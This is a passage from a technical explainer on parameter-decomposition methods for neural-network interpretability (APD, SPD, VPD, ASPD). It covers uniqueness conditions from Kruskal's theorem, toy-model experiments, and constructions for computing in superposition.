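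Kruskal's theorem says when a sum of r such pieces is the only one. It uses the k-rank of a set of vectors, the largest k such that every k of them are linearly independent. The clock arrows have k-rank 2, and so does the pentagon. As *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) states the theorem, no other sum of r or fewer pieces gives the same array if

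```
2r ≤ k_a + k_b + k_c − 2
```

*Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes that this condition allows up to 3a/2 − 1 pieces for an array with three sides of length a, which is 14 for a = 10. If there are many copies and the strength vectors are independent, then k_c = r and the condition becomes r ≤ k_a + k_b − 2. That allows up to 18 pieces for a 10×10 matrix and 3,838 for a 3,072×768 matrix, about five times its number of input dimensions. Superposition therefore doesn't rule out a unique split if a third index is available.

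*A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) gives Kruskal's uniqueness condition for any number of indices. For a matrix, which has two indices, the condition is 2r ≤ k_a + k_b − 1. Neither k-rank can exceed r, so the right side is at most 2r − 1 and no matrix meets the condition.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) points out, but some splits that fail it really are not unique. One example is the split into three pieces f_i f_iᵀ for the clock arrows, with independent strengths. It fails the condition because 2r is 6 and the right-hand side is 2 + 2 + 3 − 2 = 5. It is not unique because almost any other three directions could also produce every copy, with different strengths. Requiring the strengths to be sparse might exclude these alternatives, but Kruskal's theorem doesn't use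 sparsity.

A unique split requires each k-rank to be at least 2, so no two pieces may have parallel read vectors, write vectors or strength vectors. If the strengths of two pieces are always proportional, for example, other pairs of pieces can give the same sum, and only that sum is fixed. This fits the distinction between rank-one components and components. If two rank-one components always act together, the rank-two component they form may be meaningful even though its division into two is arbitrary.

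Stacking VPD's partly ablated matrices over many inputs gives the array that Kruskal's theorem needs, with the masks providing the third index because the ablation factors m_c change from input to input. But the masks are not known in advance, since they are part of what VPD has to find. The trained network contains only W, and training checks whether a masked matrix gives the right output, which many different masked matrices may do.

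A nonlinear layer has a third index of its own. If one matrix feeds a layer of neurons and a second reads from them, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is a sum of one rank-one piece per neuron, and the strength of each piece changes with the input. With 768 inputs and outputs, Kruskal's condition can guarantee a unique split for up to 1,534 neurons. However, the pieces of that split are the individual neurons, which often mix several functions.

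In a bilinear layer, the weights themselves form a three-way array. Such a layer multiplies pairs of linear readings instead of applying a function like the ReLU:

```
output = Σ w_j (p_j·x)(q_j·x)
```

A bilinear layer's weights form the three-way array Σ w_j ⊗ p_j ⊗ q_j. If all sides have length 768, a sum of up to 1,151 such terms can be unique. The order of the two input readings, p_j·x and q_j·x, doesn't affect their product, so the layer's behavior determines only the part of the array that is symmetric in the two input indices. Uniqueness also applies only among sums with no more terms than the original, so if two features share one term, a longer sum could still separate them.

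### Tying each piece to an activation feature

Cao and colleagues narrow the choice by learning features and pieces together. Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), is based on the idea that activations show what information is present when the network uses a piece of W and what information that piece produces.

Ideally, each piece would measurably affect only a few features, or depend on only a few. One could test this by deleting each piece and recording the change in every feature, and by deleting each feature and recording which pieces stop being active. With 36,864 features and as many pieces, as in the larger models, there are 1.4 billion pairs, too many to test at every training step.

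ASPD instead builds the connection into the decomposition. A sparse encoder turns the activations into a list of numbers, most of them zero. Number c is the amount of feature c, and it also controls piece c: the piece is on if the number is positive and off otherwise. Training reduces two errors at once. One is the error in rebuilding the activations from the features, and the other is the error in rebuilding the output of W from the pieces that are on:

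```
ŷ = Σ g_c u_c (v_c·x),   with g_c = 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise
```

A piece can therefore act only when its feature is present. The second error provides a training signal directly at the matrix, whereas VPD evaluates ablations by the network's final output. Cao and colleagues say this local signal makes the method practical for deeper models, and they apply it to one with 8 billion parameters. They also show that a transcoder, a small network trained to imitate a layer with sparse features, is a special case of the method. In ASPD, the vector v_c that a piece reads along can differ from the direction the encoder uses to detect its feature.

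The gates exclude many splits that W alone allows, but they can't bring the second error to zero for features in superposition. Suppose the gates are perfect and each feature sometimes occurs alone and sometimes with any one other feature. When feature i is alone, piece i must output W f_i. When features i and j occur together in varying amounts, the outputs of pieces i and j must add up to the right output, which is possible only if piece j outputs nothing in response to f_i. This is the condition from the linear case, so at most n features that W doesn't map to zero can meet it. With more such features, training can at best find the pieces with the smallest average error, and those pieces depend on how often features occur together.

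The features are only as unique as the solution to the dictionary-learning problem. ASPD also doesn't require its pieces to add up to W or to be ablatable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested VPD's losses for these two requirements but left them out after finding mixed or negative effects. ASPD's pieces are more clearly linked to the activations, but they satisfy a different definition of a split.

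### Pieces that merge

Sparsity can fail to distinguish rank-one pieces that share a read or write vector from their sum, because the sum is also rank-one. If eight such pieces are never active together, the merged piece gives the correct output on every input, and the network needs only one piece at a time whether they are merged or separate.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a construction from *Ping pong computation in superposition*, a 2025 post by Alex Gibson. The network divides each layer into blocks of neurons and runs one small circuit at a time. Every input carries a code for a pair of blocks. The code for one block produces a large negative bias in all the others, which sets them to exactly zero, so the signal passes only into the chosen block. The next layer sends the signal back to the first block, and it keeps bouncing between the two. The pair of blocks determines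 which weights the signal meets, and therefore which circuit runs. The circuits don't interfere because the unused blocks stay at zero.

In Bushnaq and colleagues' version, layers of width 21 hold 64 rank-one circuits, in groups of eight that share the same origin or target neurons. Each group adds up to one rank-one matrix, so eight pieces can replace 64. If the circuits are equally common, each separate piece is necessary on 1/64 of inputs and each merged piece on 1/8. Both splits total one necessary piece per input, so VPD's penalty on causal importance is the same for both. If two circuits from the same group sometimes ran together, the penalty would be lower for the merged pieces. Kruskal's theorem doesn't guarantee a unique split here either, because parallel write vectors have k-rank 1.

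VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty. If the network needs piece c at s_c of the positions in a batch, and all importances are 0 or 1, the penalty is

```
(1/number of positions) × Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c)
```

Because of the logarithm, the penalty is larger for one piece that the network needs 1,000 times than for two pieces combined that it needs 500 times each. VPD trained on batches of 32,768 positions, in which each of the 64 circuits would run 512 times and each merged piece 4,096 times. The penalty is about 9 for the separate circuits and 12 for the merged pieces, so training now favors the 64 circuits.

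Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, but they give a reason for the logarithm. An error in a component does damage every time the network uses it, so components it uses often need more precise numbers and take more bits to describe. They had seen signs of merging in trained decompositions, where some rank-one components seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the reading v_c·x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They found that too small a penalty produces fewer components, each of which mixes more jobs. They aren't confident that their formula is the best choice, and they say that how to measure a component's simplicity in general remains an open problem.

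The penalty can also decide between two splits when neither is clearly wrong. Suppose W maps two independent features, "cat" and "dog", to the same output direction, "animal". We can describe this as one mechanism that detects either animal, or as two mechanisms that share an output. Both descriptions add up to the same matrix and pass every ablation test. If the two animals are equally common and never appear together, the frequency penalty is lower for two mechanisms, because the network uses each of them half as often as it would use the single one.

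## Do decompositions of toy models obey these limits?

In a toy model, researchers choose the features, so they can compare a decomposition with a known answer. The linear algebra also predicts that a method should find one piece per feature in each matrix if the features' input directions are linearly independent. If the directions are linearly dependent, it should do so only when a ReLU after the matrix removes the interference.

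### How APD searches

APD starts with a chosen number of components P_1, …, P_C. Each has as many entries as the entire network, so a component can span several layers, but a large network would need an impractical amount of memory. Braun and colleagues train all the components together by repeating four steps:

1. Add up the components and penalize the squared difference between the sum and the network's weights.
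2. Estimate how much each component matters on each input. This estimate, the attribution, uses the gradient of each network output f_o with respect to the weights:

```
A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of (∇f_o(x)·P_c)² )
```

3. Keep the components with the highest attributions, up to a fixed total for the batch (the "top-k"). Run the network with only their sum as its weights, and penalize any difference from the original output.
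4. Penalize the kept components for having high rank.

Rank changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. APD instead penalizes the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. With p = 1/2, the penalty is 1.41 for a matrix with singular values 0.5 and 0.5, but 1 for a rank-one matrix with singular value 1. The penalty also falls when a singular value shrinks from 1 to 0.9, so it tends to make components too small.

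Gradient attributions can miss components that matter. Suppose two components contribute 1 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron. The total is −1, so the neuron is off and both attributions are zero, yet deleting the second component would turn the neuron on. Apollo Research, which developed APD, reported that deleting components one at a time gave much the same attributions, though mostly in one hand-coded network. Choosing k caused more trouble, because it amounts to guessing in advance how many components an input needs, and the results were very sensitive to that guess.

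### How SPD searches

SPD uses rank-one components and learns their causal importances, so it needs neither attributions nor a top-k. Bushnaq and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Add up the pieces of each matrix and penalize the squared difference from W.
2. Measure v_c·x for each piece and pass that number to a small neural network, which has the job of predicting the importance of that piece alone. Clip its output to between 0 and 1 to get g_c(x).
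3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each piece, and set its ablation factor to m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c.
4. Run the network with Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ in place of every W, and penalize any difference from the original output. Do the same with only one matrix replaced at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal.
5. Penalize the importances themselves.

The total loss is

```
L = L_sum + β_1 L_all + β_2 L_one + β_3 Σ g_c^p
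```

where L_sum comes from step 1, L_all and L_one come from the two tests in step 4, and the last term comes from step 5. If every importance were 1, nothing would ever be ablated and the output would be perfect, but the last term would be large. If every importance were 0, that term would vanish, but the random factors would damage pieces the network needs. Training looks for pieces that allow low importances without damage.

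Splitting a necessary piece in two roughly doubles the importance penalty, because both halves are still necessary. The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so SPD can't lower it by shrinking its pieces.

### One piece per column

Both teams tested their methods on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 5 features in 2 dimensions and with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The input directions of the model's first matrix are perpendicular, so each column should be a separate piece of the decomposition.

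In the SPD experiments, each feature was present 5% of the time. The smaller matrix has rank 2, so two pieces could reproduce it, but nearly every input containing a feature would need both. An input would therefore need about 0.45 pieces on average, compared with 0.25 when the matrix is split into five columns. In the larger model, the corresponding averages are 8.7 and 2.

To score the results, the researchers matched each column of the matrix with the piece whose corresponding column was closest to it in direction. They averaged the cosine of the angle between the two columns and, separately, the ratio of their lengths. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

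| Model | Method | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD and SPD both found the right directions, but APD's components were 6% to 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspected that the rank penalty conflicted with reproducing the output. APD was also brittle in two dimensions, where it worked only after they computed the attributions from the learned components instead of the original network. SPD gave the same result with different random seeds. In the smaller model, 15 of its 20 components shrank to almost nothing.

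These scores show that SPD can find a split by feature when an exact one exists. They don't show how it handles inputs in superposition, because only the outputs of this matrix are in superposition.

The second matrix, the transpose of the first, is a harder case because its input directions overlap. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025), an explainer on SPD, describes five pieces here too and attributes the split to the ReLU. SPD also requires a higher reading to count a piece as important in the second matrix than in the first. This fits the idealized pentagon, where an absent feature gets a reading of 0.309 when its neighbor is present, and that reading shouldn't count.

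When features collide, the decomposition needs extra pieces to reproduce the network's error. According to the explainer, five pieces are still better as long as inputs need fewer than two pieces on average.

Such collisions should be more common in the larger model. Forty directions in 10 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.28, so the threshold guarantee covers at most two features at a time, and about a third of the inputs contain three or more. The cosine similarities and length ratios don't measure how often ablation fails on those inputs.

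### An identity matrix in the hidden layer

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix between the toy model's two matrices. It returns every vector unchanged, and it receives all 5 features in 2 dimensions, or all 40 in 10. SPD split it into 2 and 10 pieces, matching the number of dimensions rather than the number of features. SPD still recovered the columns of the first matrix, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and length ratios of 0.992 and 1.031. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD failed on this model.

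The linear result predicts this outcome, although the ReLU after the decoder makes the network nonlinear. In the idealized pentagon, that ReLU doesn't make a five-piece split possible. When only feature 1 is present, in amount 1, piece 1 alone must give decoder neuron 1 a reading of 1 without raising the readings of the two neighboring neurons, which are already at their threshold. The only vector in the plane that meets both conditions is f_1 itself. A rank-one matrix that maps f_1 to f_1 has trace 1, so five such pieces have a total trace of 5, but they must sum to the 2×2 identity, which has trace 2.

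SPD's spare pieces could supply the missing −3, but it would have to be possible to ablate them whenever a single feature is present. Ablating them all would leave only the five feature pieces, and the active neuron's reading would then average 2.5 instead of 1.

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* uses a similar fake split to explain why SPD needs random masks. The split consists of the five pieces f_i f_iᵀ, which sum to 2.5 times the identity, and a filler of −1.5 times the identity. If the importance networks switched on only the piece that matches the present feature, and SPD always deleted everything else completely, the output would be perfect and each input would need one piece instead of two, so training would favor the fake split.

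Random masks reveal the noise that the filler can add. When feature 1 is present and a single random factor scales the whole filler, neuron 1's reading still averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 0.5. The true split avoids this noise because it has no idle pieces.

The two pieces that SPD found have no individual meaning, because only their sum is fixed. The network needs them together, so they form one component of rank two. Braun and colleagues had predicted in the APD paper that a linear map on d dimensions should give a single d-dimensional component, however many components the method has available.

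The count of 10 in the larger model is less informative, because any exact split of the 10×10 identity needs at least 10 rank-one pieces. If the trained features fell into perpendicular groups, the identity could split into several smaller blocks and still have 10 pieces. Checking which pieces are needed on the same inputs would distinguish this case from a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues expected nearly all of the pieces to be needed on every input.

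### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues designed a second toy model, called compressed computation. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and for each number x_i it should output x_i + ReLU(x_i). It has only 50 neurons, yet its error is lower than if it computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues dispute that this is truly computation in superposition (*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, 2026). The model still has one matrix with independent inputs and another with crowded ones.

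A fixed random matrix first assigns each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space called the residual stream. W_in, a 50×1,000 matrix, maps the residual stream to the inputs of 50 neurons, which apply a ReLU. W_out, a 1,000×50 matrix, adds the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. Finally, the transpose of the random matrix maps the residual stream to the model's 100 outputs.

The 100 input directions of W_in overlap slightly but are almost certainly linearly independent, so exact read vectors exist. These are only about 5% longer than the feature vectors. W_in can therefore be split into one clean piece per input, even without relying on the ReLU.

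W_out, by contrast, receives each function as a pattern of activity across the neurons, so at least 100 patterns share 50 dimensions, and no nonlinearity follows W_out. At most 50 functions could therefore have their own freely ablatable pieces, so W_out can't be split by function.

SPD's results match both predictions. SPD split W_in into 100 pieces, each of which mattered for only one input and used the same neurons as the original network, with nearly the same strengths. It split W_out into 50 pieces that the network needed together, so they form one component of rank 50.

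APD had given a different answer, with about 100 components in W_out that roughly matched the 100 inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues at first thought either answer was possible, but later concluded that APD was wrong because of a badly chosen top-k. This could happen because, in their version of the task, one feature is present per input on average. If k allows only about one component per feature, APD can't also use a component that almost every input needs, so each function's component has to include its own share of W_out.

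SPD can fail in the same way. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the importance penalty too high, W_out broke into roughly one piece per feature, importances that should have been 1 fell far below it, and the network's output became less accurate. When they set the penalty too low, several pieces of W_in became important for the same input. The correct split appeared in between. The right setting is easy to recognize in a toy model with a known answer, but in other networks researchers have to rely on signs such as the output error and whether some importances reach 1.

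Braun and colleagues tested their APD components by deleting a random half of them in each of 10,000 trials. With only input 42 active, the output hardly changed when they kept the component for that input, and changed a great deal when they deleted it. On ordinary data, deleting supposedly unneeded components sometimes caused large errors, because some components also helped compute a second function. Random deletion is also a lenient test, because interference among the remaining components can partly cancel. Condition (c) includes the most damaging deletions too, and 100 separate parts of W_out can't satisfy it exactly for all of those.

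SPD's result for W_in has a weakness of its own: Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method exactly 100 pieces per matrix, so it couldn't have found more. Their deeper models had spare pieces:

- With 25 neurons in each of two layers and 400 pieces available per matrix, SPD found 100 components for the inputs. Each one used neurons in both layers. The output matrices together formed one component of rank 50.
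- With 17 neurons in each of three layers, 102 functions and 500 pieces available, it found 102 components for the inputs and one output component of rank 51.

In these models, the residual stream carries each layer's output directly to the final readout, so interference in an output matrix still reaches the answer, even though ReLUs in later layers follow the earlier output matrices.

These results were less stable than the one-layer result and depended on the random seed. In the two-layer model, the pieces tended to be slightly too strong, which Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't explain. According to the *SPD paper report*, an online record of the training runs, many importances in the three-layer model stayed slightly above zero but had little effect on the output. APD had mixed more functions together in the two-layer model than in the one-layer model, and it struggled with deeper models.

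In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers by changing the importance function and adding a loss. They applied the adapted method to a toy model of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The method recovered the expected two-step circuit.

### Can there be more pieces than rows or columns?

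A commenter on the post that announced SPD argued that the method can't do much with superposition. If a matrix acts linearly on superposed features, the commenter wrote, SPD can find either an exact basis or the whole linear map, so it could never split an n×m matrix into more than max(n, m) pieces that are all in use. The commenter's example was a network with layers of width 100, 200 and 100 that works on 500 concepts at once.

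Lucius Bushnaq, the SPD paper's first author, replied that this leaves out the nonlinearities. If a ReLU follows the matrix and isn't always on, SPD can find more pieces. He conceded that no toy model in the paper shows this directly, but said he was confident of it and had seen it in a very preliminary test on a tiny language model.

The results for the toy models bear out the concession:

| Matrix | Rows × columns | Input directions | Pieces in use | Larger dimension |
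|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix, 5 features | 2 × 5 | Perpendicular | 5 | 5 |
| Second matrix, 5 features | 5 × 2 | Crowded, ReLU follows | 5 | 5 |
| First matrix, 40 features | 10 × 40 | Perpendicular | 40 | 40 |
| Hidden identity, 40 features | 10 × 10 | Crowded | 10 | 10 |
| W_in, 100 functions | 50 × 1,000 | Independent | 100 | 1,000 |
| W_out, 100 functions | 1,000 × 50 | Crowded | 50, needed together | 1,000 |

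No matrix has more pieces than its larger dimension, but the toy model's second matrix has more pieces than inputs. This shows that a ReLU can raise the linear limit.

When the network uses a matrix's output linearly, the commenter is right that crowded features can't each have a piece. The limit is then stricter than the one proposed, because it depends only on the number of inputs. For W_out, the limit is 50, not 1,000. The commenter also asked whether a rotation of five features in a plane would split into five pieces, given that the identity doesn't. It wouldn't if the network uses the output linearly, because a rotation has no null space either.

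The max(n, m) limit does not hold in general. *Ping pong computation in superposition* gives a construction that exceeds it. Gibson tested this construction on one-layer networks with 16,384 random circuits, each of width 8, in a layer of width 1,280. As in the 64-circuit version, only one block of neurons holds the signal at a time. A circuit that starts from an empty block receives zero, and one that leads to the wrong block can't overcome the negative bias there. The idle circuits are therefore ablatable in any combination, even though there are nearly 13 times as many circuits as rows or columns.

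Bushnaq is right that such splits exist, but SPD might not find them because it lacks the frequency penalty that Bushnaq and colleagues added in VPD to keep such circuits from merging. A count below max(n, m) could therefore reflect SPD's loss function rather than the network.

The commenter accepted that the limit might hold only when no nonlinearity follows the matrix, but pointed out that every output matrix in a transformer has a direct path to the final output through the residual stream. This path is linear except for normalization, so the objection is reasonable. In the example with 500 concepts, the output matrix has 200 inputs, so at most 200 concepts could have their own freely ablatable pieces there. The input matrix has only 100 inputs, but the ReLU after it could allow more than 100 pieces.

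## Do networks that compute in superposition have weights that add up?

SPD has split some toy models into more pieces than they have inputs, but those models mostly store features and recover them. Language models also have to compute new features from old ones, and they may do this in superposition too. Computing in superposition means evaluating more nonlinear functions than a layer has neurons, so several functions have to share each ReLU. Weight linearity is a riskier assumption here, because the weights into one neuron serve many functions.

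Computing with features in superposition takes a much larger network than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proved the first lower bounds on computing in superposition. It also studied the AND of two features, which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, quotes its finding that, up to constant factors, computing M such ANDs takes √M log M neurons, while storing M features can take as few as log M dimensions. When M is a million, that is about 14,000 neurons compared with 14 dimensions, ignoring the constant factors. Computation takes more because the weights have to specify every independent function and can hold only a limited number of bits, while a stored feature needs only a direction.

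The hard part is making functions share neurons. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave every AND its own threshold unit and calculated how many dimensions the stored vector then needs. With 10 of 10,000 random features present, their leading-order formulas give roughly 1,150 to 1,850 dimensions for all 50 million pairs, depending on where the threshold sits and how strictly one counts errors. Such a layer needs 50 million units, but its weights split easily because the unit for features i and j reads along f_i + f_j and no other piece writes to it. While its AND is false, scaling down the unit's weights can't push it over the threshold.

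### Computing every pairwise AND

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. If features b_1 and b_2 are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute their AND as ReLU(b_1 + b_2 − 1). The layer connects every feature to a random subset of the neurons with weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. To read off the AND of b_1 and b_2, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

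Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature connects to each neuron with probability 0.1. Features 1 and 2 share about 100 neurons. If only these two features are present, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If only features 1 and 3 are present, about 10 of the 100 neurons connect to feature 3 and output 1, so the average is 0.1 instead of 0. The layer computes 499,500 ANDs, about 50 per neuron.

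For a fixed error and a fixed number of features present, the required width grows only as a power of log N when each of the N features has its own input coordinate, and as √N, up to logarithmic factors, when the inputs are themselves in superposition. Hänni and colleagues also add error-correcting layers, which let deep networks of width D imitate circuits of width about D^1.5.

The input weights in this design do add up. Let c_i be the list of zeros and ones that marks which neurons feature i connects to. For inputs in superposition, the input matrix is

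```
W_in = Σ c_i f_iᵀ
```

with one piece per feature, the same form as an associative memory. But no piece belongs to an individual AND. Deleting the piece for feature 1 destroys all 999 ANDs that involve it. The half-million ANDs exist only as different ways for a later layer to average the neurons, so W_in splits by input and not by function.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that one can read every AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, so being able to read a function from a layer is no evidence that training built a mechanism for it.

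### Packing many small networks into one

Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended this idea in 2024 from ANDs to arbitrary circuits. They start with T small networks, each with its own task, and build one large network that can do all the tasks, provided that only a few of them, z, are active on any input. Each layer works as follows:

1. A matrix E_t with random perpendicular columns places the activations of small network t in the large residual stream. The T small spaces overlap, because there isn't room to keep them all perpendicular.
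2. Multiplying the residual stream by E_tᵀ recovers the activations of network t, plus some interference from other active networks. Its own input weights, w_t, then act on the result.
3. A matrix V_t copies the input of each small neuron to r large neurons chosen at random, where r is about the logarithm of the number of large neurons. Many small networks share each large neuron.
4. After the ReLU, the large network averages the r copies, applies the small network's output weights, w'_t, and writes the result back to the residual stream with E_t.

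Adding up these steps over all the small networks gives the large weight matrices:

```
W_in = Σ V_t w_t E_tᵀ          W_out = (1/r) Σ E_t w'_t V_tᵀ
```

Both are sums of one part per circuit, so weight linearity holds by design.

Bushnaq and Mendel estimated that the large network needs about z times as many parameters as all the small ones together, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the width of a network quadruples its number of weights, so it should roughly quadruple the number of circuits it can hold. If each circuit had its own neurons, doubling the width would only double that number. No design could do much better, because the weights have to specify every circuit.

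Linda Linsefors found that their noise estimate was right for one layer but wrong for several. An idle circuit should have zero activations, but its weights are still in the sum, so they receive a little of the active circuits' signal and transform it. In the next layer, some of the result returns to the active circuits as noise. With T circuits of width d in layers of width D, each layer multiplies the noise by about √(Td/D) unless something suppresses it. For example, a thousand circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000 would double the noise at every layer.

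Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected construction in 2025. It is a plain stack of ReLU layers without a residual stream:

```
W = Σ E_t w_t U_t
```

Here E_t copies each neuron of circuit t to S large neurons, and U_t averages the copies from the previous layer. A fixed rule assigns the copies so that neurons from two different circuits share at most one large neuron. Idle circuits must also ignore small inputs. The flat part of the ReLU then turns off every large neuron that no active circuit uses, so noise can return only through the few neurons that active circuits keep on.

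At layer l, from layer 2 onward, the noise in an active circuit is about d√((l − 1)zT)/D. In the example with a thousand circuits and one active, this is 0.13 at layer 2 and 0.25 at layer 5. If the construction must also work on the worst inputs, it can hold on the order of D²/(z²d²) circuits, up to logarithmic factors. This capacity still grows with the number of weights, while storage capacity grows exponentially.

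### Why output matrices are different

The original scheme had a second problem, which matters for parameter decomposition. Its W_in and W_out are both sums over circuits, but only W_in is followed by a ReLU that removes the idle circuits' contributions.

Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons holds 10,000 one-neuron circuits, with each circuit's neuron copied onto r neurons of the layer. When one circuit is active with value 1, its r neurons in the layer each output 1. About 10r other circuits share each of those neurons, and their output parts also read it with weight 1/r. The squared readings of these idle circuits add up to r × 10r × 1/r² = 10 for any r. If each part writes in an unrelated direction, the total noise is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long as the signal. An associative memory with 10,000 random pieces in 1,000 dimensions has the same ratio.

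Bushnaq therefore expects networks to build W_in by adding up many per-circuit parts, but mostly not W_out. He said he had mistakenly expected the same of W_out until Linsefors corrected him. An output matrix could pass the whole pattern of neuron activity forward, and the next input matrix could then pick out the circuits, with a ReLU to clean up afterward. Such a W_out would be a single high-rank component. SPD found this arrangement in the compressed-computation model.

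### Rotations and blocks

Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the corrected construction by setting a network's weights by hand. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own random angle, once per layer. A plain rotation doesn't ignore small inputs, so each circuit also has a switch α, which is 1 when the circuit is active and 0 when it is idle. Two neurons renew the switch at every layer:

```
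new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)
```

This sets any α below 0.25 to 0 and any α above 0.75 to 1, which removes small errors. Two more neurons compute the rotated vector, and their bias keeps them at zero while the switch is off.

The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of width 4, which would need 2,228 neurons if they didn't share. Each circuit neuron had six copies. With one circuit active, the average circuit beat guessing for the first four of five rotations, and every circuit did for the first two. With two active, every circuit beat guessing only for the first rotation. With three active, at least one circuit failed to beat guessing even on the first rotation. Once the noise got past some of the idle circuits' switches, it turned on more neurons, which let through more noise.

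The construction works reliably when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. For circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, that allows 250 circuits, as many as would fit if each had its own neurons. So at this size, the reliable range ends where superposition would begin. If the same limit holds in larger networks, one of width 10,000 could hold 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 if each had its own neurons.

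Linsefors and Bushnaq also added small negative weights to the sum of circuits to cancel the circuits' average interference. The rotation circuits resemble one another, so their interference would otherwise tend to push neurons in the same direction. Deleting idle circuits would remove some of the interference that the negative weights cancel, so ablating some combinations of idle circuits may change the network's output.

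Alex Gibson's ping-pong construction has no noise because only one circuit runs at a time. With blocks of size d, a layer of D neurons has (D/d)² ordered pairs of blocks, and each pair can hold a circuit. The network also needs D/d + log₂(D/d) extra neurons to encode the chosen pair, and two extra layers to load the input and unload the result. For six-layer circuits of width 8, the construction reaches about two thirds of the limit Gibson derives by counting parameters. It doesn't extend directly to several circuits running at once.

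The ping-pong weights split exactly, but they are an easy case. When 16,384 circuits share 128 blocks, each neuron serves 128 circuits, but each weight between two blocks belongs to only one. Heimersheim had complained about the toy models in the APD and SPD papers for a similar reason. Every weight in those models can be assigned to exactly one component, so they hardly test whether overlapping mechanisms add up.

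### One neuron, several inputs

Heimersheim saw the designs of Hänni and colleagues and of Bushnaq and Mendel as reasons for optimism about weight linearity. He also gave an argument against it. When several inputs feed one ReLU neuron, its response to any one of them depends on the others. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 0.5), where a comes from one mechanism and b from another:

| a | b | Output | Output after deleting b's weight |
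|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

To turn the neuron on, a must exceed 0.5 when b is 0, 0.1 when b is 0.4, and 1.3 when b is −0.8. Because this threshold depends on b, no single function of a describes what a's mechanism does. Heimersheim concluded that a network's weights would have to be quite special for each mechanism to work independently of the others.

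The weights still add up, since (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1), and b's weight can be ablated whenever b is exactly zero. This fails when both mechanisms are active, or when interference makes b nonzero although its feature is absent. Storing copies of each circuit's value in several neurons reduces the error. If the network reads each value as the average of six neurons and two active circuits share one of them, a shift of 0.4 in that neuron changes the average by at most 0.07.

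Heimersheim also described a weaker requirement than weight linearity, based on an idea of Bushnaq's. Every ablation in the description should have the same effect as some change to the network's weights. Suppose a network's mechanisms include A and B. One change to the weights might remove A, another B, and a third both, without the third being the sum of the first two. A parameter decomposition would miss such mechanisms because it finds only parts that add up.

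Bushnaq replied that he knew of no general framework for computation in superposition without weight linearity. This is some reason to expect additive weights, but people designing a network to hold many circuits would naturally start by adding the circuits' weights together, because that makes the noise easy to estimate. The constructions prove that additive weights can compute in superposition, but not that training finds such weights. Heimersheim knew of no confirmed example in a trained network.

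### The dispute over compressed computation

The compressed-computation model, with its 100 functions and 50 neurons, had seemed to be a trained example. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Bhagat and colleagues trace the model's advantage over computing only 50 of the functions to the residual stream. The inputs' directions overlap slightly there, so the residual stream mixes a little of every input into every output. To correct for this, the neurons have to produce

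```
ReLU(x) + M x
```

where M is a fixed matrix that depends on the overlaps. The model's advantage might therefore come from the linear term Mx instead of the 100 ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues rebuilt the model without the residual stream so that they could choose M freely. With M = 0, the network did no better on sparse inputs than the simple strategy of computing half the functions, which has a loss of 0.083 per function. A random M restored the advantage over this strategy, and the loss fell as the entries of M grew, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. When they removed M from a trained network and continued training, the advantage disappeared immediately.

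The weights also fit this explanation. The neurons read and write mostly within the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. Hand-built weights derived from M alone also beat the simple strategy, though by less than the trained network does. Bhagat and colleagues haven't fully worked out the trained network's mechanism, so they conclude only that the model is probably not computing in superposition.

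SPD split this model's W_in into 100 pieces, but that result is now weak evidence about computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues did not decompose their own versions of the model.

### A different loss

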